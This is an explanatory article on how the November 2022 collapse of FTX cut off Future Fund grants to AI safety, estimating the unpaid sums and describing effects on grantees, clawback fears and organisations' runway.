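# The funding shock to AI safety after the collapse of FTX in November 2022

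## AI safety funding before November 2022

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by the American trader Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had also set up a charity, the FTX Foundation. Its grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, spent most of 2022 funding projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. When FTX failed, the fund stopped paying. Many of the people still waiting for money worked on AI safety, a small field with few other funders.

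AI safety is the attempt to prevent harm, especially catastrophe, from advanced AI systems. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of designing systems that do what their users intend. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant data up to the end of 2024, lists the field's costs as salaries, computing power, equipment and office space. The term "AI safety" usually excludes work on racist or sexist software. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, noted that people who study such software usually call their subject AI ethics, and regretted the split.

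Most of the donors who paid for AI safety were close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In Kahn's account, the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord had pushed the movement towards longtermism, the view that future people count equally with people alive now. On that view, human extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Longtermists therefore give high priority to funding work on the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and powerful AI. Some effective altruists also "earn to give", taking highly paid jobs in order to donate the proceeds. Bankman-Fried said this was why he had gone into finance.

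There was little funding outside this circle. The *Overview* guesses that academics received about $1 million from other sources in a normal year, and notes that effective altruist funders also supported most of the university groups. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder. The *Overview* very roughly estimates that four AI companies spent a total of $32 million a year on safety researchers, but that money went to their own staff. There were also windfalls, the biggest from cryptocurrency. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, received a $665 million donation, and an anonymous donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $15.6 million.

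### The funders of 2022

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that the organization recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before. Most of that went to causes unrelated to AI. Through the end of 2022, about 70% of all its funding had gone to global health, farm animals and similar causes, and about 30% to what it called longtermist grantmaking, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the community of people working on them. Technical AI safety research received about $25 million in 2022, not counting AI policy or field-building (the courses, fellowships, offices and groups that bring people into the work).

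The Future Fund was less than a year old. The *Overview* estimates from the fund's public list of grants that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, and warns that this is too high if many of the grants never went through. In about six months, the fund had promised a sum of the same order as Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants for the whole year, though the comparison is loose because the two figures use different definitions of the field.

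The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a smaller funder, passes on money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who made his fortune with Skype. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists 28 grants for the second half of the year, totalling about $9.5 million. The largest, $2.18 million, went to the Alignment Research Center. Other grants went to causes outside AI safety, including an election reform group and an organisation that wants people to have more children. In an earlier round, SFF had given $1.27 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

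The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made the small grants. According to its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), it made 327 grants worth $12.16 million over the sixteen months from January 2022, or about $9 million a year. The *Overview* estimates that between half and two thirds of LTFF's money goes to AI safety. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, which made it the natural place for students and independent researchers (people on personal grants, with no employer) to apply. A sister fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), supported the movement's own groups and projects.

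These funders were not fully independent of one another. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported that about 45% of its 2022 income came from Open Philanthropy. The Future Fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and his team regularly asked its staff for advice on grants. Most of the funders' money ultimately came from three fortunes: Moskovitz and Tuna's, Tallinn's and Bankman-Fried's.

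### What the Future Fund had given by June

The Future Fund opened to the public at the end of February 2022 with a team of four: Beckstead, MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. When it published its first full figures that June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million through three routes (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Of these, filed under AI | AI total |
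|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The fund rounded its figures, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

A regrant was a grant recommended by someone outside the Future Fund, from a budget the fund had given them. More than 100 people had such budgets, which ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and their names were not public. Anyone could apply to the open call during a three-week window. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 4% of them. Staff-led grants were ones the fund's own team found.

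Forty-one grants of $500,000 or more made up $109 million of the $132 million. Another 119 grants, each under $50,000, totaled about $2 million, and almost all of them were regrants. Many of these small grants went to individuals early in their careers, who could lose their whole income if they lost a grant. More than twenty students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing.

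AI accounted for 29% of the fund's grants but only 15% of the money it granted. The field relied on the fund more than these shares suggest, because some of the $34 million granted under the separate heading "Effective Altruism" paid for things that people in AI safety used. For example, Lightcone Infrastructure received $2 million to run the discussion forum LessWrong, host conferences and maintain an office space.

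Bankman-Fried's largest AI deal was an investment, not a grant. According to Kahn, Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, a company that builds advanced AI models and researches their safety. That money bought shares and is not included in the figures above.

### Why recipients planned on growth

The FTX Future Fund (2022) said in its launch announcement that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The larger figure drew more attention, and would have exceeded Open Philanthropy's giving to all causes in 2022. The fund's commitments never came near $1 billion. They totaled $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022).

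Applicants still had good reason to request large sums. The announcement called for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the application form included a question about how much money a project could use per year "at maximum scale". Requests had no upper limit, but applications for less than $100,000 were not eligible for the open call. Some applicants requested hundreds of millions of dollars.

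The regranting programme also suggested that more money would follow. The Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial, and regrantors had used about $31 million by mid-June. Part of a regrantor's pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same project directly. A small first grant could therefore look like a step towards a larger one if the work went well.

People made career decisions based on this funding. One regrantor came across a paper by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm.

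Open Philanthropy, like the Future Fund, planned to give more. At the start of 2022 it aimed to roughly double its giving that year and to triple it by 2025, but it changed the plan when falling share prices reduced its assets. So for most of the spring, research groups deciding whether to hire had heard from the two biggest funders in their field that much more money was coming.

### From approval to payment

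One of the larger AI grants from the Future Fund's open call gave $1.5 million to Cornell University so that the mathematician Lionel Levine could work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Two people read every application to the open call, and two or more outside specialists reviewed most of the successful ones. In the usual process, described by Beckstead (2022) in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, a staff member or regrantor first recommended a grant. A staff member then screened it for red flags, such as legal trouble, bad publicity or interference with another funder's work, and consulted colleagues if something needed a closer look. Technical experts gave an opinion if the subject required one. A second staff member endorsed the grant, and somebody else reviewed it independently before the final approval. Regrants had a lighter review,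 which mostly checked for possible harms and usually produced an answer within 72 hours.

After the Future Fund approved a grant, the money still had to be paid, and it could come from more than one source. Beckstead told an applicant that a grant might come from the non-profit FTX Foundation Inc. or from a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at another charity from which a donor directs gifts), and that investments in companies might be made some other way. Universities also ran their own checks on the donor. Administrators at three University of California campuses asked for basic facts about the foundation, such as its address and charitable status. The Irvine campus said it could not confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity, and that without proof it would have to charge its full rate for overheads. The Future Fund allowed universities 10% for overheads.

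Large grants often cover several years, and donors commonly pay them in instalments. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, a sister charity of the Future Fund, with payments due in April 2023 and April 2024. The Future Fund listed a $1 million grant for the Federation of American Scientists to employ two people on immigration and AI policy for three years.

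The word "grant" is too vague for measuring the losses. A commitment is a grant that a funder has told the recipient it will pay, whether or not it has paid any of the money yet. The unpaid commitment is the part that had not reached the recipient when payments stopped. When Open Philanthropy later invited affected recipients to apply for help, it asked for the two amounts separately on its form, and at least one applicant had to ask what the second one meant.

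The difference between money committed and money received matters most for an organisation's runway, the number of months it can operate on the cash it holds. A group that spends $50,000 a month and has $300,000 in the bank has a runway of six months. If it also holds a commitment for another $600,000, it will probably plan as though it had eighteen months, and sign leases and employment contracts to match. If the commitment then fails, the group has eighteen months of obligations but only enough cash for six.

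The Future Fund had no endowment, whereas an endowed foundation can usually meet its commitments because it already owns the assets it will pay from. Bankman-Fried described his giving as "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and said he was not liquid enough to endow the fund. His wealth was largely stakes in his own companies and cryptocurrency tied to them, and cash moved to the charity as grants fell due. A promise of money for 2024 therefore depended on FTX still having cash in 2024. Even the $100 million "set aside" for regrantors was a budget line with no protected funds behind it.

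An endowment would have been only a partial safeguard, because directors who suspect that their money came from fraud cannot lawfully keep giving it away, and a court may freeze it. An early gift to an independently controlled foundation would have been more likely to survive, particularly if the foundation had sold any FTX shares for cash while there were many buyers.

Grantees could lose even money they had already received, through a clawback, which is a bankruptcy estate's legal demand for the return of money the company paid out before it failed. American law lets an estate reverse certain payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it if the recipient was an insider. For fraudulent transfers, the federal limit is two years, and some state laws allow up to six. FTX's 90-day window opened in mid-August 2022, so grants paid that autumn looked the most exposed,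 but recipients of earlier grants could not be sure of keeping them either. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, found that some researchers were trying to return their grants in spring 2023, before anyone could order them to.

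## The week payments stopped, and how much was left unpaid

### 8 to 11 November 2022

FTX's troubles became public in early November, when the news site CoinDesk reported on the balance sheet of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A large part of Alameda's assets was FTT, a token FTX itself issued. Customers began to doubt that the exchange could repay them, and within days they tried to withdraw billions of dollars. On Tuesday 8 November FTX stopped processing most withdrawals, and Bankman-Fried announced a tentative sale to a rival exchange, Binance. Binance backed out the next day.

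By Wednesday 9 November, the Future Fund had told at least one grantee that payouts were on hold. The fund had just finished a large round of regrants, so many people had been approved but not yet paid. Some had assumed that the money for committed grants was already in a separate legal entity and would be protected if FTX failed.

At that point, grantees could still hope that payments were only delayed while lawyers worked out whose money the fund held. The donor-advised funds that paid some of the grants also had reason to wait, since creditors might later make claims against them.

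The Future Fund's team resigned on the evening of Thursday 10 November. In an open letter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. It looked likely, they wrote, that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They gave no total and did not list the grants affected. They offered an email address where grantees could reach them, and promised to answer questions as private individuals. The other signatories were Avital Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. (Howcroft dates the letter to 11 November, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, had the story out by eight on Friday morning, New York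 time, and gives Thursday.)

The five were the fund's staff and advisers, though some press reports called them its board. The FTX Foundation's website listed its board as Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and two senior FTX executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, according to a New York Times article that the Khaleej Times republished. So once the team had left, the only people with formal authority over the foundation were executives of the failing companies.

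FTX, Alameda and dozens of affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on Friday 11 November (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*). Bankman-Fried resigned from the company. A bankrupt company cannot keep making gifts while it owes creditors, and some of the fund's grants had come directly from companies in the filing. The pandemic preparedness group 1Day Sooner had received $25,000 in May by wire from North Dimension Inc., one of more than 130 entities in the case. In April 2023, FTX still would not tell Howcroft whether the foundation was part of the proceedings.

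### Committed, paid and unpaid

Several totals circulated after the collapse. Two pairs are easy to confuse because the totals in each pair match but measure different things.

| Amount | What it counts | As of |
|---|---|---|
| $132M | All Future Fund commitments | June 2022 |
| $132.7M | Grants on the fund's public web pages | Autumn 2022 |
| $160M | All Future Fund commitments | 1 September 2022 |
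| $90M | Money "given" through the Future Fund | October 2022 |
| $90M | Future Fund commitments that nobody would ever pay | After the collapse |
| $190M | Donations by all FTX-linked charities | November 2022 |

The $160 million is the fund's own figure for what it had pledged. The $132 million it reported in June was also a total of pledges, but reporters did not always describe the sums that way. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, wrote that the fund had "awarded" the $160 million, and a day later that it had "pledged" it. Howcroft wrote that the fund had "spent" the $132 million.

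The September figure of $160 million probably includes regrants. The June total of $132 million included $31 million of them, and the fund expected at the time to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would have brought the total to $157 million. If the September figure excluded regrants, the fund's other grants would have had to rise from about $100 million to $160 million in eleven weeks, with its open call already closed.

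The best direct evidence of how much was left unpaid is one sentence in Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. A "person familiar with the matter" said that some $90 million of promised grants would never be paid. One anonymous source is weak evidence for the most important number in this story. But the source was probably close to the fund, because they also knew how often it updated its website and that one of the bankrupt subsidiaries had supplied millions of dollars of the grant money.

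The other $90 million figure dates from before the collapse. In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. Bloomberg's figure instead covers money that was never paid out. The Times cautioned that it was unclear how much of the foundation's money had reached recipients and how much was set aside for later instalments.

If "given" mostly meant "paid", the two figures are fairly consistent. Adding $90 million paid to $90 million unpaid makes $180 million of commitments, $20 million more than the fund had reported on 1 September. That increase is plausible because the fund approved a large round of regrants afterwards. Subtracting the $90 million given from the $160 million committed leaves $70 million unpaid at the start of September, before counting newer grants. Neither calculation proves Bloomberg's source right, but an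 unpaid total far outside $70 million to $100 million would be hard to reconcile with what the foundation said in October.

The FTX Future Fund did not leave $160 million unpaid, though the claim still circulates. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* puts the sum that never reached grantees at about $160 million, but the same page lists $132 million as distributed in the fund's first four months. The $160 million figure could be right only if the fund had paid out almost nothing all year. 1Day Sooner received $350,000 in August, in addition to the $25,000 in May.

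### The Anthropic investment

The newsletter article *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022) cited a much larger sum from The New York Times, which found that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Of this, $500 million was FTX's investment in Anthropic, which made up most of the $580 million funding round that Kahn said Bankman-Fried led.

The $500 million that FTX invested in Anthropic is not part of the unpaid funding, because Anthropic had already received the cash. FTX held shares in return, and when it went bankrupt, those shares became an asset the estate could sell to repay creditors. The estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which changed who owned the shares but took no money from Anthropic.

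The investment was also safer from clawback than a grant. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover a payment, among other grounds, if the company was in financial trouble and got less than reasonably equivalent value in exchange. A grant meets the second condition because the donor gets nothing back. An investor who pays a fair price for shares does get something back, and these shares rose in value. Anthropic lost a rich backer who might have invested again but had never committed to doing so.

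### An estimate for AI safety

Excluding Anthropic, the Times count leaves about $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety, close to the *Overview*'s estimate of $32 million. Nobody connected with the fund has said how much of that money went unpaid, so any figure has to be estimated from proportions.

The simplest estimate assumes that $30 million of the $160 million in commitments was for AI safety, that $90 million of the total went unpaid, and that the same share of AI safety money went unpaid as of the rest. That share is 90/160, or about 56%, which means roughly $17 million of the AI safety money went unpaid.

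A base of $190 million is also reasonable, because the $160 million may have left out regrants, or commitments the fund made in September and October, after all. (The $190 million in the table above is a separate figure, which Beaty and Gamboa report for all the FTX charities together.) If AI safety's part of the larger base was still $30 million, about $14 million of it went unpaid. But regrantors favoured AI, which received $11 million of their first $31 million. If they divided another $30 million in the same way, AI safety had about $41 million in commitments, and about $19 million of that went unpaid.

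The fund's public grant list provides another estimate of AI safety's share. A copy from late July 2022 contains 112 grants and investments worth about $91 million. On a fairly strict reading of the descriptions, around $12 million of this was for AI safety. That excludes Lightcone's $2 million, for example, because the grant also paid for things unrelated to AI. The largest AI safety item is $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit on top of language models. On this reading, AI safety was 14% of the total, and the same share of the missing $90 million would be about $12 million.

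The list grew after July. In a reply to *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (ben.smith, 2022), the forum user Marcus Abramovitch added up the public grants and got a total of $132,745,920. Dividing the *Overview*'s $32 million for AI safety by his total gives a share of 24%, which implies that about $22 million was unpaid.

| Basis for AI safety's share | Share | AI safety money unpaid, if $90M was unpaid in all |
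|---|---|---|
| $30M of $160M | 19% | $17M |
| $30M of $190M | 16% | $14M |
| $41M of $190M, with later regrants favouring AI | 21% | $19M |
| $12M of $91M, July list read strictly | 14% | $12M |
| $32M of $132.7M, later list | 24% | $22M |

If the fund's total unpaid commitments were anywhere from $70 million to $100 million, rather than $90 million, the range would widen to about $10 million to $24 million. A fair range is therefore $10 million to $25 million, with $17 million as a reasonable central estimate.

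The weakest assumption is that AI safety grants went unpaid at the same rate as everything else. The rate may have been higher, because the last round of regrants was largely unpaid when the money stopped, and AI was over-represented among regrants. The fund's totals also include about $18 million of investments in companies, such as $10 million for the vaccine developer HelixNano. Companies usually receive an investment all at once, and hardly any of these were in AI safety. If the fund had already paid all of these investments, the unpaid share of the remaining commitments rises to 63%, and the $17 million estimate rises to $19 million. The rate could also have been lower, because AI safety had many small grants for a summer or a few months of work, which a funder would normally pay all at once.

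Because the sums are small, a single grant can change the estimate a good deal. If Ought had already received its whole $5 million and the other $25 million went unpaid at the average rate, the AI safety gap is about $14 million. If Ought had received nothing, the gap is about $19 million.

The middle estimate, $17 million, is about two thirds of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical AI safety research in 2022, and nearly two years of grants from LTFF. It leaves out money that helped AI safety indirectly, such as any unpaid part of the fund's $13.9 million grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose conferences and student groups brought people into the field.

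### Instalments, refusals and hopes

The unpaid $90 million covered more than one year's budgets. ProPublica's grant from Building a Stronger Future, though outside the Future Fund's totals, is an example of how such grants were spread out. The newsroom had received a third of its $5 million in February 2022. The other two thirds, about $3.3 million, went on hold in November, but the next payment was not due for another five months. ProPublica had time to look for other money, and told its staff that the reporting would continue. In AI safety, the Future Fund had promised $100,000 to pay for research assistants over three years for Claudia Shi, a PhD student at Columbia University. A group waiting for its first payment was much worse off than one that had lost its third payment, even if the unpaid amounts were the same.

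Some of the listed grants were never going to be paid because the recipients had turned them down. The Future Fund offered $7.5 million in July to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but the group's trustees refused the money after checking the donor. Kahn at first named the group among the fund's notable recipients, then updated his article after its founder, Max Roser, wrote to him that it had received no money and would not take any. MITRE, an American research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on bioweapons and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. Neither organisation would tell Bloomberg why it had declined.

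Together these two offers came to almost $8 million, or 6% of Abramovitch's total. Subtracting known payments from the public list counts these offers as losses, although nobody lost anything. The list also leads to an undercount because it omits the newest grants, which were the least likely to have been paid. The fund updated it only quarterly, and an update was due when FTX failed.

Other grantees had been paid but were not spending the money. 1Day Sooner still had its $350,000 from August and told Bloomberg it had no immediate plans to spend it, given the uncertainty. No count of unpaid commitments includes this money, although for the time being the group was no better off than if the payment had never arrived.

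Counting money that grantees only hoped to receive could distort the unpaid total more than anything else. Goodly Labs, a non-profit whose Public Editor project uses volunteers and machine learning to label misinformation in news articles, had a listed grant of $500,000. It had also heard that it could expect up to $30 million. That is as much as the Future Fund had earmarked for all of AI safety, and a third of the $90 million that Bloomberg's source said would go unpaid. An organisation that hires staff or turns down other donors because it expects such money can be badly hurt when the prospect disappears. But the fund had not committed the money, so it does not count towards the $90 million.

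## Researchers and students left without income

Individuals who received Future Fund grants usually lived on the money. Independent researchers have no employer to pay them while they look for new funding, so they have to rely on personal savings. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a researcher who expected to make about $90,000 that year reported spending about a day on each grant application and typically getting an answer in a month, so a gap between grants might be short in a normal year. But in November 2022, many people needed new grants from a handful of funders in the same week.

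Organisations were often better able to absorb the loss than people living on a single regrant, who had no other funder. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in the year. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would set the money aside and intended to return the full amount to FTX's customers or creditors. It called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap.

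Some individuals were also relying on an approval without a contract, since the fund could approve a regrant within days and leave the paperwork for later. A contract might not have got them paid, because the donor had run out of money, but they could at least have shown it to a university or another funder.

Some grantees had been promised money but had received none. Others had received part of their grant and had planned their year around the rest, and some had the whole grant in the bank but were afraid to spend it. Open Philanthropy invited applications for help from people who had never received "some or all" of their funds, and from people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. Grantees who were partly paid are the hardest to trace. For example, the fund's grant list does not show how much of Claudia Shi's three-year grant had arrived.

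### Promised and never paid

Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 for tuition of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. Those costs came to about $56,000 a year at the exchange rate Howcroft used, so the grant would have covered nearly three of the four years he expected the PhD to take.

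The money had not come by November, but Kettnaker expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he read about FTX's collapse, he did not at first connect it with his own funding. Then, he told Howcroft, "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked". His college gave him until 31 January 2023, less than twelve weeks after the bankruptcy, to find another source of funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. He had formally paused his degree, though he described it to Howcroft as being forced to drop out.

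The founder of the Altruistic Agency lost both his own pay and his organisation's entire budget. A software developer with more than fifteen years' experience, he began giving free technical help to groups and individuals in effective altruism in January 2022. EAIF paid for the first six months, during which he worked with about 45 clients, fixing websites and email and checking security. By his own data, this saved them at least 900 hours. One client was a Future Fund regrantor, who encouraged him to ask for enough money to expand. He planned to hire a full-time developer and a director of operations in 2023 and to serve as executive director himself.

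He had decided to set up the new organisation in Brussels and move there from Amsterdam. His employment contract with it would have met the requirements for living in Belgium. But the type of foundation he had chosen needed approval by royal decree, and until that came he could not open a bank account or finish the Future Fund's checks. He was still waiting on 9 November, when he learned that payouts had stopped. He lost the next year's entire funding, both hires, and the contract on which his residency depended.

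He had not signed anything or received any money, and after a few days he thought this was lucky. He thought FTX money would have tainted the agency, and he would rather lose a year than build it on what might be the proceeds of crime. He immediately resumed fundraising and expected to charge in future for help beyond the first few hours, with larger clients paying the market rate.

Neither man was an AI safety researcher. Some of the agency's clients worked on existential risk, but others worked on climate, animal advocacy or mental health. The two cases are good evidence that someone could lose a place at university or the right to live in a country because of a broken commitment, but they don't show how many people in AI safety went through the same thing.

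A third grantee, who did not mention a field, had an approved grant from the fund but had received no money. In a comment on *FTX FAQ*, a guide that the forum user Hamish Doodles compiled in November 2022, the grantee asked whether another funder would look at the application. Someone replied that many people were probably in the same situation, including some who had already made "important and irreversible decisions", and suggested asking again in a few weeks. The grantee answered that a few weeks would be a big problem because a co-founder might leave in the meantime.

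### Paid and afraid to spend it

In their resignation letter, Beckstead and colleagues did not advise grantees on money they already had. Early advice on the Effective Altruism Forum was to avoid spending it, if possible, until lawyers had explained the risk of clawback. Grantees were later told that anyone paid by a bankrupt FTX company within the 90-day window should expect a request for all or part of the money. Nobody knew how much the estate would try to recover. One person asked whether the rule covered a travel grant. Another, who had received a grant in March, was not especially worried but might have avoided spending a more recent one.

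People living on a grant could spend it on rent, but if the FTX estate then demanded it back, they would owe money they no longer had. If they kept it untouched, they needed another income.

The worry grew in February 2023, when FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and warned that it could sue those who did not. The announcement did not mention the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a lawyer at the American firm Cozen O'Connor, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of the fund's grants, which ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. An American student with a grant of more than $150,000 was trying to return the money anyway.

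Grantees also disagreed about what they owed morally. *If you received FTX grant money you should return it* accuses them of becoming "armchair lawyers" over the details of clawback while showing almost no empathy for the customers whose money had disappeared. Others on the forum replied that people who had already done the work had earned their pay, and that taking it back would only create another victim. This argument is stronger for individuals than for institutions. A commenter on *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* pointed out that an individual who works for a grant could have sold that labour to someone else. A cancer charity that spends a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research has given up nothing comparable, because it exists to fund that research.

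In the post, a freelance researcher named Elizabeth gives a detailed first-hand account of a regrant. She received two grants totalling $33,000 in the summer of 2022 to find or train research analysts who could do work like hers. By November she had spent about 80% of the money on her own salary and on researchers she was trying out. She stopped spending it when she heard that FTX was in trouble. This was easy for her because she sometimes had other clients and kept savings for when she did not. Her regrantor had already allowed her to use what was left for any reasonable project, and she had a long list of ideas.

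Elizabeth eventually decided that people should give up FTX money they had neither spent nor earned, counting as spent any costs the grant had led them to take on. She knew a woman who had quit her job and moved to another country, assuming the money would keep coming. Elizabeth thought this was a stupid decision even without the fraud, but she still counted the cost of moving home and starting again as money already spent. She did not think people should ruin their lives to return a grant.

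The main legal threat ended in November 2024, when the two-year deadline for clawback suits passed. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the estate appeared not to have asked for an extension. Grantees should have been safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the time limit there was six years, but doubted that the estate's lawyers would bother with such a small sum. Another had waited for the deadline and then donated the whole grant to charities working on global poverty. Elizabeth spent months emailing the estate to offer it the unspent fifth of her grant. She got no answer, and planned to donate the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, partly because FTX had never shown much interest in American poverty.

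### Where people went

Nobody appears to have counted the people who lost income, or followed them afterwards. In the fund's announcements, Howcroft found at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million for university-linked projects. These figures include grants that had already been paid. The student who was trying to return a grant believed, based on the numbers in online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That estimate looks high. By June 2022 the fund had made only 119 grants of less than $50,000, to recipients of every kind. It approved many more regrants that autumn, but the estimate could be right only if nearly all of them went to students, or if the student was also counting people paid through other organisations.

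Regrants are the biggest gap in the record. Elizabeth recalled that they paid "many independent AI safety researchers", which fits AI's large share of the regrants made by June. But the newest regrants never appeared on the public list, and outsiders could not ask anonymous regrantors whom they had recommended. Austin Chen, whose organisation Manifund names its own regrantors, questioned that secrecy in a reply to Young's *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026). He respected the aim of not distorting relationships in the community but thought secrecy might not have achieved it.

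The public list names people in AI safety, such as Thomas Kwa and Andi Peng, but either could have been paid in full before November. No independent AI safety researcher seems to have published an account of both how much they lost and what they did next. Other people's next steps are on record: Kettnaker left his university, the agency's founder looked for donors, Elizabeth had other freelance work, and her acquaintance moved home.

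People who wrote in public may also have been unrepresentative. The agency's founder and the grantee with the restless co-founder were both appealing for money. Someone who found a new grant within a fortnight had less reason to post, so the few surviving accounts could make the damage look worse than it was. They could also make it look milder, because someone who took a job outside the field may have stopped reading the forum.

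There is some evidence that the hardship was limited. In the comments on *FTX FAQ*, a forum user pointed a grantee to small emergency grants from the non-profit Nonlinear. The grantee replied that this was not really an emergency. They wanted to find out quickly whether normal funding was available, and the worst case was "going back to 'normal' jobs". Many people in AI safety could probably have done the same. *My first year in AI alignment* describes the experience of a researcher who began 2022 expecting to return to software engineering, but spent almost the whole year on alignment research, alone and without a mentor. The review mentions no lost grant, and in December the researcher was considering several more months on the same project.

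Independent researchers with funders other than FTX could continue their work. One former Amazon engineer was studying AI safety on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid him 75% of what he had earned as a contractor. In the winter after the collapse, he was accepted to a two-month research programme in Berkeley. He then hoped to join an AI safety organisation or DeepMind's safety team, or to apply for another grant if neither hired him. He did not know how FTX's failure would affect his chances.

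One option for PhD students was the Future of Life Institute, which offered five-year fellowships for doctoral research on existential risk from AI. The fellowships covered tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research expenses. Existing students could apply if they had no other funding for such work, but the deadline was 15 November, only four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

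An ordinary job was a worse substitute for a grant when the recipient had already given something up to take it. It would not have paid for Kettnaker's degree, and the agency's founder would have needed an employer in Belgium to replace his lost contract. A programmer between alignment projects faced much less personal risk, and the engineer on LTFF's grant would have earned more by going back to contracting. In a case like his, most of the loss would have been to AI safety research, which would have had one fewer person working on it.

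## How organisations cut and reordered their work, winter 2022 to 2023

Organisations that lost Future Fund money still had to pay their staff at the end of November. Before deciding what to cut, directors had to work out how long their remaining cash would last, which they could not do from the bank balance alone.

### How long the cash would last

A hypothetical organisation spends $100,000 a month. It has $900,000 in the bank, $400,000 of it from FTX, and expects another $1.2 million from the Future Fund. In October 2022 its director plans for 21 months. In November the organisation loses the expected $1.2 million, and its runway falls to nine months. If the director also sets aside the FTX money in case the organisation has to return it, the runway falls to five months.

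| What the director counts | Amount | Runway at $100,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cash held plus the expected grant | $2.1M | 21 months |
| Cash held | $900,000 | 9 months |
| Cash held, without the FTX money | $500,000 | 5 months |

The $500,000 belongs to the organisation, but the director can spend it freely only if the donors attached no conditions, and donors often attach some. A charity may not be able to spend money given for a conference on a researcher's salary, so it can have cash in the bank and still miss payroll.

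Working out how much FTX money an organisation had could take a long time. Effective Ventures, which consisted of one British and one American charity, was the legal home of around a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its staff had to establish which of the two charities held money from FTX, which of Bankman-Fried's companies counted as FTX, and how much the projects had already spent. They also had to find out what had happened to promised Future Fund payments that had not arrived.

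Setting aside the unspent part of an FTX grant might not be enough if the bankruptcy estate demanded the whole grant back. Suppose the invented organisation had received $600,000 from FTX and spent $200,000 of it before November. It would have to repay that $200,000 from its other cash, which would leave $300,000, enough for three months. The groups that had spent their grants fastest were therefore in the most danger.

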